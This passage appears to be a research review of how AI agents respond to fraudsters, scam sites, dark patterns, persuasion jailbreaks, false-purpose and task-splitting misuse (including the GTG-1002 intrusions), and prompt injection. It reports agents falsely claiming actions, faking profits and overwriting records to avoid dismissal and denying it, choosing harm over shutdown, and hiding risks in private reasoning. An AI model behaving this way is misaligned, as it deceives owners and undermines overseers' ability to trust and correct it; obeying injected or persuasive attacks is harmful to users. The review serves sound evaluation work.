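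Agents can also lose very different amounts when attackers succeed at similar rates. In Chinese, attackers succeeded about equally often against Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi 2.5, but Kimi lost an average of ¥864 per task and Opus lost ¥142.

The ranking changes with the language. GPT-5.4 was the second most resistant model in Chinese, but Gemini 3.1, MiniMax 2.7 and Claude Opus 4.6 were all more resistant in English. He and colleagues conclude that resistance to social engineering depends on language and culture. Their evidence is weaker than it looks because the English tasks use different characters, apps and stories from the Chinese ones, so the tasks rather than the language may explain the change in ranking. Either way, a good result in one language is weak evidence that an agent will resist manipulation in another.

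Agents rarely checked what the attacker told them. In Chinese, they checked about 14.5% of the checkable claims on average, even though their system prompt required them to verify suspicious requests through an independent channel. DeepSeek v4 checked the most but still fell for three quarters of the attacks. GPT-6 checked few claims and fell for the fewest attacks, so it seems to have relied on general caution.

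The same habit appeared when real relatives and colleagues made legitimate requests. Eight of the ten models that took this test carried out at least 87% of the requests in Chinese, but no model checked first and then completed the request in more than 28% of cases. Seed 2.0 carried out every request without checking any of them, which works when requests are legitimate but leaves the agent's owner exposed to fraud.

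He and colleagues argue that the chance to check is the main defence, because attack success rises sharply between Level 2 and Level 3, where relatives stop answering. But at Level 3 the attacker also gains detailed records about the owner, and each plan contains five to eight requests instead of one to three, which gives an agent more chances to fail. No level combines a well-informed attacker with relatives who tell the truth. The low rate of checking is another reason for doubt, since an agent gets little protection from people it doesn't contact. Changing one condition at a time could show how much checking helps.

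Each model made between 54 and 287 ungrounded action claims across the 160 Chinese attacks, but no more than three across the 40 legitimate requests in Chinese, so the attacks seem to prompt them. He and colleagues see the claims as evidence that some of the models' apparent safety is superficial. That is only partly right, because the owner still keeps the money if the agent doesn't make the payment, whatever it claims. A false claim to have called the police might also deter a fraudster. The danger is that the owner believes the claim and doesn't call the police or the bank.

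All these results come from a single attacker, GPT-5.4, in text conversations. Another attacker might produce a different ranking, and a human fraudster could also use voice calls or forged documents. However, real banks can delay a payment or ask for a second confirmation, and the imitation apps do neither.

### When the fraudster also gives the agent commands

In the second version of each task, the attacker's messages also contain commands to the AI system, for example to ignore its safety rules. This changed the top of the ranking. The attack success rate rose from 18.1% to 68.8% against GPT-5.4 but fell from 35.0% to 15.6% against Claude Opus 4.6. In English, it also rose against GPT-5.4, from 43.1% to 72.5%, and fell against Opus, from 40.6% to 23.8%.

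The agent may obey a command of this kind, but the command also gives the attacker away, because a worried mother has no reason to write instructions for an AI system. According to He and colleagues, Opus became more defensive once it noticed the commands. GPT-5.4 apparently obeyed them more often than it treated them as a warning sign. This explanation fits the results, but He and colleagues did not test it separately.

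The commands often reduced agents' losses, even when more attacks succeeded. Qwen3-8B lost an average of ¥3,536 per Chinese task without the commands and ¥891 with them. He et al. suggest that the agent either made a small payment quickly or refused outright, so the attacker never reached the larger requests. GPT-5.4's average loss instead rose from ¥53 to ¥496 with the commands.

Among the better models, how well a model resists a false story does not predict how well it resists injected commands. Someone who chose GPT-5.4 for its resistance to false stories would have an agent that fails two thirds of the time once the fraudster adds commands. He et al. conclude that the two abilities are independent, which is too strong, because the four models that did worst without commands also did worst with them.

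### Fraudulent websites

Many frauds involve no conversation, because the victim comes to the fraudster's website. Wu and colleagues rebuilt 363 such sites in 26 languages for ScamWorld, including fake shops, investment schemes and loan offers. They started with 88,009 web addresses reported by victims, watchdogs and authorities, and recovered many of the pages from archives. Each agent starts on one of the sites with an ordinary task, such as buying a course, in which the last step, usually a payment, is harmful.

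Real scams often become obvious only after the victim has paid, when the goods never arrive. No agent could notice that in advance, so every site in ScamWorld shows a sign of the fraud before the last step, such as a rental deposit that doesn't count towards the rent. Wu and colleagues had to add such a sign to about half of the scam sites. The test therefore measures whether agents act on visible evidence, and better-disguised scams could fool them more often.

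In each run, the agent takes the harmful step, stops and warns the user, or does neither. In a separate test, the researchers asked the agents directly whether each site was a scam. They also included 53 legitimate sites, so that an agent couldn't do well by refusing everything.

| Model | Took the harmful step | Stopped and warned | Recognised scams when asked | Called legitimate sites scams when asked |
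|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 11% | 79% | 96% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 18% | 79% | 88% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 18% | 81% | 100% | 9% |
| Kimi K3 | 23% | 76% | 99% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 26% | 72% | 99% | 2% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 35% | 65% | 98% | 6% |

GPT-5.6 Luna did neither in 10% of its runs, mostly because of its own limitations, so its low rate may be partly due to runs that didn't get far enough to pay. All six models completed at least 94% of their errands on the legitimate sites, so general reluctance to act does not explain the results.

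How well a model recognised scams when asked did not predict whether it would take the harmful step. Claude Haiku 5.5 recognised the fewest scams but was among the least likely to take the step, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash recognised 98% and took it most often.

In 164 of the 220 runs where an agent named a risk and took the harmful step anyway, it mentioned the risk only in its reasoning and never in its responses. An owner or monitoring program that read only the responses would have seen no warning.

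Agents were much readier to pay than to hand over secrets. They took the harmful step in 28% of scams that asked for a payment, but in only 2% of those that asked for passwords, card details or access to a cryptocurrency wallet. The type of fraud mattered too:

| Type of fraud | Average across models | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|
| Investments with implausible returns | 34% | 11% and 58% |
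| Goods that the seller cannot supply | 31% | 16% and 49% |
| Hidden subscriptions | 26% | 12% and 38% |
| Payment to a private person's account | 22% | 10% and 39% |
| Malicious downloads | 8% | 5% and 16% |
| Fake login or card forms | 7% | 4% and 10% |

Models sometimes fell for obvious scams. One site promised an 8,000% return after 450 days, and five of the six models confirmed a $200 investment. On another, an agent paid 200 roubles to withdraw a 100-rouble bonus, after noting that the payment was required. But the scams that fooled the most models usually looked like ordinary shops or services requesting an ordinary payment. Of the 363 sites, 186 fooled no model and 13 fooled all six.

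Agents may be more willing to pay because they believe the user's request authorises it. When agents expressed a concern but went ahead, they nearly always cited the request as their reason. Some treated a spending limit as approval for any charge below it, including fees the user had never heard of. Others, given the same kind of request, stopped because the user had not agreed to the site's terms. If these explanations are accurate, agents need a clearer rule about what a request authorises as well as better fraud detection.

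Two further experiments with three of the models support this. Telling the agents that their payments were real and irreversible made almost no difference, so a belief that no money was at stake probably doesn't explain why they paid. When the request included one extra sentence telling them to check for scams before paying, the rate at which they took the harmful step fell by 24 percentage points. The agents could evidently recognise most of the frauds but needed a reason to act on what they saw.

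An agent that is reluctant to disclose secrets may still be persuaded to do so in conversation. He et al. report a recurring failure in which the attacker sends the agent a link to a fake page, and the agent fetches the owner's real password from the password manager and enters it. In ScamWorld, no one tries to persuade the agent through conversation.

Agents on websites, like those in SEA, rarely investigated signs of fraud. After the sign of fraud appeared, the agent opened a page with the site's terms, reviews, contact details or company information in only 13 of the 492 runs that ended in the harmful step. Wu and colleagues also allowed two models to consult other websites, but neither did so in 100 runs.

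### Manipulative design, and how agents compare with people

Two studies of dark patterns compare agents with people, which neither SEA nor ScamWorld does. Dark patterns are interface designs that steer visitors into choices they didn't intend, such as a pre-ticked box for paid insurance. They are common on the websites of genuine companies, so an agent will encounter them far more often than outright fraud.

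In *DECEPTICON*, Cuvin, Zhu and Yang (2025) tested agents against dark patterns in 600 tasks on artificial websites and 100 on saved copies of real ones. A typical task is to buy flowers on a site that has already selected expensive delivery. The agents could always avoid the dark pattern and still finish the task. They completed at least 98.7% of the tasks on versions of the artificial sites without dark patterns, so those sites were not too hard for them in themselves.

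*SusBench* (Guo, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026) used live websites instead. A browser extension added dark patterns to pages from 55 companies' websites as the pages loaded, creating 313 tasks. The researchers told 29 people they were taking part in a simulated shopping experiment, and 25 of them assumed the patterns came from the websites.

The two studies reached opposite conclusions about agents. The table gives the share of attempts in which a dark pattern worked:

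| Who did the task | Cuvin and colleagues, artificial sites | Cuvin and colleagues, real sites | Guo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 31.0% | 33.4% | 32.5% |
| GPT-5 | 70.8% | 69.9% | 31.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.6% | 68.0% | 36.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 68.3% | 67.5% | 34.0% or 37.6%, depending on the software |

The results for people were almost the same in both studies. The 31.0% is the share of attempts in which people fell for a dark pattern, not the share of participants who ever did. The same models, however, did about twice as badly in the first study as in the second. That difference must come from the tasks, the scoring or the software that connected the models to the browser.

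One possible cause is how Cuvin and colleagues made their artificial sites. An agent attempted each task, and the software that generated the dark patterns used the results to make them harder to avoid. This could produce patterns that catch agents unusually often but catch people no more often than other patterns do. The researchers ran only one round of this process to limit the effect. The process also can't explain the results on real sites, where nobody adjusted the patterns and agents still did about twice as badly as people.

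The tasks also differ in how much choice they leave the agent. In one of Cuvin and colleagues' tasks, the instruction was to buy the best air fryer, and a pop-up urged visitors to buy a particular model before it disappeared. An agent that chose that model counted as manipulated, although the instruction had left the choice open. In the second study, the manipulative option was often an extra the user had not requested, such as a trial subscription. An agent that sticks closely to its instructions would avoid the extra, but might still treat a pop-up as useful information when choosing an air fryer.

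The results for false signs of popularity, such as invented reviews, fit this explanation. These tricks worked on agents in 60% to 94% of attempts in the first study, but in only 6% to 7% in the second. They worked on people in 18% of attempts in the first study and 9% in the second. Tests of dark patterns with the same name can therefore measure quite different weaknesses.

Guo and colleagues found no statistically detectable difference between people and agents overall. With only 29 participants, mostly young and well educated, the study could have missed a moderate difference. It also excluded the 6% to 13% of tasks in which an agent never responded to the dark pattern. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that agents are always easier to manipulate than people.

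Cuvin and colleagues also claim that more capable models are easier to manipulate. When they let Gemini 2.5 Flash reason for longer, dark patterns worked in about 71% of attempts, up from 38%. In one example, the model dismissed a pop-up as marketing when it could reason only briefly, but when it could reason for longer, it later returned to the pop-up and took it as a hint that the product was good.

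Part of the rise may have a simpler explanation. With the smallest reasoning budget, at least 45% of attempts ended with the agent neither finishing the task nor falling for the dark pattern. Many of those agents may never have reached the dark pattern. The same could be true in the researchers' comparison of small and large Qwen models, since the smallest completed only 12% of its tasks. A fairer comparison would count only the attempts in which the agent encountered the dark pattern and then made a choice.

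The second study shows more clearly which designs work. People and agents alike avoided about 90% of the patterns that used guilt, false popularity or an apparent obligation to do something else first. They avoided only 45% of those with confusing wording, 29% of the preselected options and 11% of the hidden fees and conditions. Hidden fees are harder to avoid than obvious pressure because someone has to look for them.

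How an agent reads a page also affects which advertisements it avoids. Agents that worked only from screenshots avoided about 66% of pop-up advertisements, while those that also received the page's code avoided at least 93%. The code revealed close buttons that were hard to see in the image. But the screenshot-only agents did better with advertisements disguised as ordinary buttons, avoiding 84% compared with 45% to 69% for the others. The other agents' software sometimes separated a button from the word "Advertisement" above it. A company that changes how its agent reads pages should therefore repeat its tests, even if the model stays the same.

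All the models in these two studies date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. The closest test of more recent models is the hidden subscriptions in ScamWorld, which agents still fell for in about a quarter of runs.

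## Testing whether persuasion and pressure lead a model to cause harm

In the frauds described in the previous section, outsiders deceived an agent working for someone else. Sometimes the manipulator is the agent's own user or the person who wrote its system prompt. Being wary of strangers does not protect the model in these cases, because it has to refuse the person whose instructions it normally follows.

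Developers train models to refuse certain harmful requests, but they also train them to be helpful, and most requests deserve help. Manipulators can exploit this in four ways:

- They can appeal to authority, friendship or an earlier favour. Such appeals give no good reason to comply, but a model has learned from a great deal of text in which people respond to them. The people who rated its answers during training also tended to reward politeness and cooperation.
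- They can lie about who they are and what they want. Many requests are acceptable from some people and not from others, and a model usually has no way to check who is asking.
- They can split a harmful aim into smaller requests, each of which looks like something a helpful assistant should do.
- They can threaten the model or raise the stakes, for example by writing in its instructions that the company will replace it after bad results. A model trained to complete tasks may then treat honesty as an obstacle.

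Real attacks often combine several of these methods, which makes it hard to tell which one worked.

### Appeals that work on people

The psychologist Robert Cialdini groups the influences that make people agree to requests into seven principles of persuasion. In *Call Me A Jerk*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025), including Cialdini, tested whether these principles also work on language models. In 28,000 conversations, they asked GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, either to insult the user or to explain how to make a restricted drug. The model complied 33.3% of the time without a persuasion principle in the prompt and 72.0% of the time with one.

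The researchers then ran a larger study, using only requests about drugs, to test whether models that reason before answering are still vulnerable to persuasion. In *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash how to make six regulated substances. For each persuasion principle, they wrote a persuasive prompt and a control prompt of similar length, tone and context. They ran every combination of model, substance, principle and prompt version 500 times, for a total of 126,000 conversations.

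A language model rated each answer as showing no, partial or full compliance. Full compliance required details such as quantities or temperatures. The model's ratings agreed well with those of two people (a correlation of about 0.73). Dolan (2026) reports in *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails* that compliance, including partial compliance, rose from 35.3% to 51.3%. It rose for all 21 combinations of model and principle, and the rise was statistically significant in 19.

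The table shows compliance without and with each principle:

| Principle | What the prompt adds | Insults, GPT-4o mini | Drugs, three later models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | An expert's support | 32% → 72% | 25% → 35% |
| Commitment | A smaller request that the model has already granted | 19% → 100% | 47% → 83% |
| Liking | Praise | 28% → 50% | 19% → 26% |
| Reciprocity | A favour to the model | 12% → 23% | 24% → 31% |
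| Scarcity | A shortage of time | 13% → 85% | 54% → 63% |
| Social proof | A claim that others do the same | 90% → 96% | 57% → 76% |
| Unity | A shared identity or bond | 2% → 47% | 23% → 45% |

Some effects were much larger than the average. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, reports that a claim of shared identity raised Claude Haiku 4.5's compliance with requests about one steroid from 6% to 66%.

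However, the persuasion principles were not the only thing that affected compliance. Compliance with the drug study's control prompts, which contained no persuasion principle, ranged from 19% to 57%, even though they covered the same models and substances. Judging by the published example, the control for commitment was just the plain question. Models complied with it 47% of the time, more often than with the persuasive prompts for authority, liking, reciprocity and unity, so a malicious user would often have done better by simply asking than by using one of these four appeals.

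The same control makes the commitment result hard to interpret. In the persuasive version, the model had already answered a related chemistry question, while in the control it had answered nothing. The model may have complied to stay consistent with its earlier answer, or because one chemistry answer in a conversation makes another more likely. A fairer control would include an earlier exchange on a different subject.

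The 51.3% is also a poor estimate of how often persuasion unlocks dangerous information. The researchers chose substances that models refused to discuss only some of the time, because differences would have been harder to see with a substance that models always refused. Their results therefore don't show how persuasion affects firmer refusals. The ratings also measured how specific an answer was, not whether the chemistry would work.

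The average increase was much smaller in the later study, at 16 percentage points instead of 39. Meincke and colleagues think models that reason before answering are more resistant. But the earlier study also used an older model and an easier request. The later one never tested its models with reasoning switched off, so it can't show how much reasoning helped. All four models were among their companies' smaller ones, and newer versions have since replaced them.

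### A false purpose

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected hackers using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into other organisations' networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the attacks to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. Claude was trained to refuse such requests, so the hackers claimed that they worked for legitimate security companies and that Claude was taking part in defensive testing.

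This lie suited the task because security companies do break into networks with the owner's permission, to find weaknesses before criminals do, and they use many of the same tools as criminals. GTG-1002 relied mostly on widely available testing software. The owner's consent is what separates a test from a crime, and the commands don't show whether the owner gave it.

The hackers' software also divided each attack into technical tasks and gave them to separate copies of Claude, so that each task looked legitimate by itself. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the most important steps, such as using stolen passwords. In one typical sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results.

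The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. It eventually detected the sustained activity and spent the next ten days investigating and banning accounts as it found them.

Claude also misled the hackers, though probably not on purpose. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries. The hackers had to check its results, which slowed them down. These false reports resemble the ungrounded claims about taking actions that agents made when fraudsters approached them.

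GTG-1002 is the best-documented case of a false purpose working outside a laboratory, but it was not an experiment. Anthropic doesn't report how often Claude refused or how many other groups tried a similar story and failed. The attackers also split the work into small tasks, so the case doesn't show whether the false purpose would have worked alone. Anthropic is the main source for the facts. *Anthropic Cyberattack Report Sparks Controversy* reports that independent researchers disputed its claim of an unprecedented automated attack, but that dispute is mainly about how new and how automated the attack was, which matters less here than whether a false purpose could get Claude to take part.

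Misuse has continued with later models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cyberattacks, influence campaigns, fraud and other operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

### Splitting a harmful aim into parts

Most earlier tests of whether agents will help with crimes gave the agent a single harmful instruction. *Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) introduces STING, a system for testing how agents respond when a user works towards a harmful aim over a whole conversation.

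STING replaces the malicious user with language models. One writes a plan that includes an innocent-looking identity and divides the harmful aim into phases. Another talks to the agent and tries to get it to complete each phase in turn. Two more judge whether the agent refused and whether it completed the current phase. Their feedback determines what the simulated user does next. Each plan gets up to 10 turns, and STING tries up to 10 plans for each task.

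The tasks come from AgentHarm, an earlier collection of harmful assignments for agents. Talokar and colleagues used 44 of them, each worded in four ways, for a total of 176. AgentHarm scores an agent on how many of the necessary steps it carried out, for example whether it used the right tools in the right order. A score of 100 means that it passed every check. The table compares a single instruction with STING in English:

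| Model | Single instruction | STING, up to 5 plans | STING, up to 10 plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next | 35.1 | 67.8 | 72.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 31.2 | 57.2 | 61.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 45.9 | 47.6 | 50.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 24.3 | 29.7 | 34.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16.0 | 28.0 | 32.3 |

The score roughly doubled for Qwen3-Next, DeepSeek and Claude, and rose by 40% for GPT-5.1. Gemini's increase was small enough that it could be due to chance. Claude Sonnet 4.5 would have looked clearly safer than GPT-5.1 in a test with single instructions, but the two were about equally easy to misuse with STING.

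Part of the increase comes from repeated attempts, because the agent's score for each task is its highest across all the plans, while the single instruction gets only one attempt. STING also gives the user a false identity, so it doesn't test splitting by itself. To separate these effects, researchers could repeat or reword the single instruction ten times, with and without the false identity.

Talokar and colleagues also tested X-Teaming, a chatbot attack that likewise uses long conversations and several plans. It did worse than a single instruction against all five agents, and scored only 2.2 against Claude with up to five plans. Repeated attempts over many turns are therefore not enough on their own, at least when the attack is designed to make an agent write something harmful rather than do something harmful.

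An attacker also cares how soon an attack succeeds, because each attempt costs time and money. Talokar and colleagues call an attack successful when the agent completes every phase of a plan. If *D*(*s*) is the share of tasks on which at least one of the first *s* plans has succeeded, their measure is the sum

*D*(1) + *D*(2) + … + *D*(*S*),

where *S* is the largest number of plans allowed. Suppose that an attacker may try three plans and eventually succeeds on 60% of tasks against two different agents. Against one agent, all the successes come with the first plan, so the sum is 0.6 + 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.8. Against the other, the attacker has succeeded on 10% of tasks after one plan, 30% after two and 60% after three, so the sum is 1.0. The agents have the same final attack success rate, but the first is much cheaper to misuse.

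An attack that completes every phase doesn't necessarily do the most harm. When the prompts didn't hint at which tools to use, attacks succeeded on about 50% of tasks against GPT-5.1, but its AgentHarm score was only 31.4. An agent can sometimes satisfy a phase by writing an answer from memory, without taking any action. A company mainly worried about the actions an agent takes should give more weight to the AgentHarm score.

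### Whether the language matters

Earlier studies found that chatbots were easier to jailbreak in languages with less text available for training. Talokar and colleagues tested whether this also holds for agents by translating the tasks and tools into Chinese, French, Ukrainian, Hindi, Urdu and Telugu. They estimated the chance that the next plan would succeed if all the previous ones had failed, and compared it with the chance for the same task in English.

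Language had no consistent effect on how easily the models could be misused. Gemini 3 Flash was easier to misuse in French, Ukrainian and Urdu than in English, while Qwen3-Next was harder to misuse in Hindi and Telugu. GPT-5.1 showed no clear difference in any language. Chance alone would produce about one apparent difference across the 18 comparisons, so some of these five are probably real.

Poor performance in the less common languages could have hidden a greater willingness to help with crimes. To test this, the researchers gave the agents harmless versions of the tasks, and the scores were similar in every language. Errors by the judges don't seem to explain the result either. People checked a sample of the judges' decisions across all seven languages, and at least 98% of the refusals and completions the judges reported were correct.

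This is stronger evidence than the comparison of Chinese and English by He and colleagues, because the tasks were the same in every language. But it concerns misuse by a user, not fraud by a stranger, so agents still need to be tested in the languages their owners will use.

Talokar and colleagues also varied how much the models reasoned. The reasoning version of Qwen3-Next scored 14.5% lower than the ordinary version in English. GPT-5.1 was safer with reasoning than without it, but slightly less safe at its highest reasoning setting than at the medium one. More reasoning can help a model notice a harmful aim, but also help it carry out the task. All five models date from 2025, so their scores are a better guide to how the attack works than to how current models would do.

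### Threats and high stakes

An owner can push an agent towards harm without asking for anything harmful. Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Survive at All Costs*, set up an agent to manage a company's accounts and report its profit or loss to the board. In the system prompt, they warned the agent that the company would dismiss it after consecutive losses, and made clear that it worked autonomously and that people might not be watching everything it did.

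The agent then received accounts for five years, with profits in the first two and losses in the last three. Lu and colleagues ran the test five times with each of four models: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.1 and GLM-4.5. The table adds up the 20 runs:

| Year | Company's true result | Runs with a false profit | Runs in which the agent overwrote the accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Profit | 0 | 0 |
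| 2021 | Profit | 0 | 0 |
| 2022 | Loss | 7 | 7 |
| 2023 | Loss | 10 | 7 |
| 2024 | Loss | 14 | 9 |

Every model reported the profitable years correctly, so the false reports were not due to poor arithmetic. The agents often also changed the original data, which destroyed the evidence. When the researchers asked about the changes, every model except GLM-4.5 denied having made them, even when shown proof.

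The profitable years show that the agents could do the job, but they are a weak control for the threat because the agent had no loss to hide in those years, whether or not it was threatened. Lu and colleagues report no runs in which the company made a loss but the agent's position was safe. Agents might have reported some false profits in such runs too, for example to please the board or because the prompt had hinted at weak supervision. With only five runs per model, differences between the models mean little.

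The researchers also wrote 1,000 short scenarios in which an AI system must choose between accepting shutdown and harming others to protect itself. They asked 20 models to state a choice in both a "superficial thought" that users would see and an "inner thought" that would stay hidden. GPT-5-Chat made the harmful choice in 0.9% of its superficial thoughts and 92.7% of its inner ones. Claude Opus 4.1 did so in 1.5% and 2.9%, respectively, and refused to choose in about a third of the scenarios.

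The 92.7% is weak evidence of a hidden wish to survive, because asking for a public thought and a secret one encourages the model to write a character with something to hide. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that these may not be the models' real thoughts. Their later experiments suggest that the format matters a great deal. Three small models chose harm in 4% to 8% of cases when asked for a single choice, compared with 14% to 46% in their inner thoughts.

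The single-choice format tests pressure better because the researchers could add a few sentences to a scenario and leave everything else unchanged. When those sentences stressed that the agent's mission was important and that shutdown would end it, Qwen3-8B's rate of harmful choices rose from 8.2% to 46.4%. The rate slightly more than doubled for the two other small models. Owners who want good results might write something similar without intending harm. The next step would be to repeat this comparison with larger, current models that can act instead of choosing between two written options.

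### Persuasion about an unrelated subject

Jeong, Houmansadr and colleagues (2026) tested whether arguing about politics affects an agent's later work, such as researching a medical question or writing a program. They call this effect persuasion propagation.

They first asked an agent for its opinion on a controversial subject. Some agents then read an argument for the opposite view, and others read neutral material of similar length. Both groups had to restate the position in their own words and commit to it. A third group skipped this stage. All the agents then did an unrelated task, either researching a subject on the web or writing a program. The table gives averages for some of the measures:

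| Measure | No conversation | Neutral conversation | Persuasive conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web research: time taken | 83 s | 61 s | 96 s |
| Web research: websites visited | 2.5 | 2.1 | 2.4 |
| Coding: time spent on the program | 21 s | 51 s | 25 s |
| Coding: average size of a revision | 8.3 | 5.0 | 7.9 |

Compared with neutral conversation, persuasion increased the time agents spent on web research by 56% and halved the time they spent on coding. Jeong and colleagues conclude that persuasion affects later work. But on all four measures, agents that had read a persuasive argument were closer to agents that had read nothing than those given the neutral conversation were. Something about the neutral material may therefore explain much of the difference.

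The agent's change of opinion probably did not cause the changes in its later work. Its web activity increased by a similar amount whether or not the argument had persuaded it. Combinations of persona and persuasion tactic that changed more opinions also did not reliably produce larger changes in later work.

In a separate experiment, the researchers wrote a belief or disbelief into the conversation just before the task. Agents assigned a belief made 3.2 searches on average, compared with 4.4 for those assigned disbelief. This shows that a stated position can affect an agent's unrelated work without any persuasion.

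None of these changes is harmful in itself. An agent that visits fewer websites might miss something important or might just be more efficient. The main experiments also used GPT-4.1 nano, a very small model from 2025, and the results varied widely from run to run. For now, persuasion propagation is not a proven danger, but it is a reason to start important tasks in a new conversation, which takes little effort.

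### Whether the model believes what it is told

Several of these experiments suggest that models often comply without believing the story they are told. A chance to check the facts should protect a model that complies because it holds a false belief, but it helps much less when the model doesn't believe the story in the first place.

Appeals to authority are the clearest example. In the example that Meincke and colleagues published, the request comes from a famous scientist who died decades ago. A model with information about her death can hardly treat the request as really hers. It may instead process the request as part of a story, or respond to her name as people in its training data respond to experts. Meincke and Shapiro also told Dolan that models are more likely to comply if a survey of people supports the request, but that a survey of AI systems has no effect. This fits the idea that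 models reproduce human social habits, though people's opinions could also be better evidence than AI systems' opinions of what is acceptable.

The model's beliefs about the user may matter more. Meincke and Shapiro said, without giving figures, that compliance falls sharply when a model recognises a persuasion tactic, and some models wrote in their reasoning that the user was flattering them. By contrast, the agents that Wu and colleagues tested on scam websites often named a risk and paid anyway, perhaps because they distrusted the website but still trusted the user who had sent them there.

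Of the lies in these cases, GTG-1002's is the most likely to have worked by making the model believe something false. Anthropic writes that the hackers "convinced" Claude, but it published none of Claude's reasoning from the attacks. Claude may have believed the story, or it may have followed any user who offered an acceptable reason. An experiment could distinguish the two by giving a model the same story, sometimes with evidence that it is true and sometimes with evidence that it is false. If the model helps equally often in both cases, its help doesn't depend on believing the story.

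Splitting a task works as long as the model does not recognise the overall aim. The separate copies of Claude could not see that aim because the hackers' software hid the wider plan from them. The agents in STING could see the whole conversation, including the phases they had already completed, and many still continued. Access to the full history is therefore not enough to make a model recognise the aim of a series of requests.

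The accounting agents had read the losses before reporting a profit, so they were not mistaken about the facts. They may have believed they would be dismissed, or they may have been acting out a story about an agent in danger. Lu and colleagues found a pattern in the activations of three small models that was stronger when the models made self-protective choices. Strengthening the pattern made harmful choices more common, and weakening it made them less common. This suggests that something like a motive for self-preservation influences the choice, but it can't show whether the motive belongs to the model or to a character it is playing.

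## Testing whether an agent obeys instructions hidden in what it reads

An attacker can use prompt injection to make an agent do harm without telling it anything false. The attack works by getting the agent to treat planted text as an instruction, and the agent can obey that text even when it correctly recognizes that a stranger wrote it.

### How a document can give orders

David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a simple case in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. A recruiter's software uses a language model to score each CV against a job's requirements. One candidate hides text in their CV telling the model to approve it. The software joins the recruiter's instruction and the CV into one sequence of text, and the model predicts what should come next. If the hidden text affects that prediction as an instruction would, the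 candidate gets an interview.

Labels can mark where the CV begins and ends, but the model learns from examples not to follow instructions between them, so an attacker can look for wording that the examples didn't cover.

Users often want an agent to follow instructions in a document, such as the steps in a program's setup guide or the requests in a manager's email. A developer therefore can't defend against hidden instructions by training the model to ignore every instruction in a document. The agent has to work out which instructions its user would want it to follow.

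A fraudster, by contrast, needs the agent to believe a story, such as a cousin's illness, which the agent can check by contacting the family. An injected command may contain no factual claim to check, which may be why some models that resisted false stories well did badly when He and colleagues added commands to the fraudster's messages. Attackers can also combine the two methods, for example by claiming to be the user's employer within the injected text.

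### What a sound test measures

A test of prompt injection needs a legitimate task as well as an attack. Suppose that a user asks an agent to read 20 emails and list the meetings they mention. The tester has put a command in one of the emails, telling the agent to send the user's bank statement to an outsider. The agent could respond in four ways:

| What the agent does | Finishes the user's task? | Carries out the injected goal? |
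|---|---|---|
| Lists the meetings and ignores the command | Yes | No |
| Lists the meetings and sends the bank statement | Yes | Yes |
| Sends the bank statement but never lists the meetings | No | Yes |
| Stops work when it finds the command | No | No |

An agent that never finished anything would have an attack success rate of zero, the best possible score, so the tester also needs to record how often the agent completes the user's task, both with and without an attack.

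The runs without an attack also show how often the agent raises a false alarm, either by refusing to continue or by warning of an attack. These runs should include harmless text that looks like a command, such as a colleague's request for a reply by Friday. An agent that treats every such request as an attack would be of little use for handling email.

AgentDojo, a test environment that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2024, pairs a user's task with an injected one in this way. Later researchers have used its tasks with different scoring rules. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) used two. In its competition, an attack succeeded only if the agent completed both tasks, but an automated attack succeeded if the agent completed the injected task, whether or not it completed the user's. The stricter rule counts only the second row of the table above as a success, and the looser rule also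 counts the third.

The stricter rule counts only the attacks that a user is least likely to notice, because the agent still completes the requested work. But it excludes other attacks that do just as much damage, such as one that steals a bank statement but keeps the agent from producing the list of meetings the user asked for.

### Public competitions

Researchers who write their own attacks may miss methods that other people would think of, so several groups have held public competitions in red-teaming, which means attacking a system with its developer's permission to find weaknesses.

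*The Attacker Moves Second* describes a competition to attack ten models and five defences. The best competitor overall won $8,000, and whoever found the shortest successful attack on a challenge won $200. Others could take that $200 by finding a shorter one, which encouraged people to keep working on challenges already solved.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a larger competition, which ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Participants attacked agents built on 22 models, some of them not yet released, from eight developers, and didn't know which model they were attacking. They could write to an agent directly as its user or plant instructions in the data it read. The tools were simulated, so a successful attack did no real damage. AISI, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind sponsored the competition.

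The security company Gray Swan, whose website hosted that competition, has since built one that covers only instructions hidden in content that agents read, the IPI Arena (for "indirect prompt injection"). According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, Gray Swan held rounds in the last quarter of 2025, the first quarter of 2026, and April, June, July and August of 2026. Participants try to make agents leak private data, destroy data, compromise a system or make payments that the user didn't intend. Frequent rounds matter because a developer can train a model to resist attacks from earlier rounds, and only new attacks will show whether the model has learned to resist injections more generally.

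Reflection is also taking part in a three-week Gray Swan contest with large prizes, in which people attack agents in the software that customers use. The contest tests both the model and the safeguards around it, so its results should be closer to what an owner can expect.

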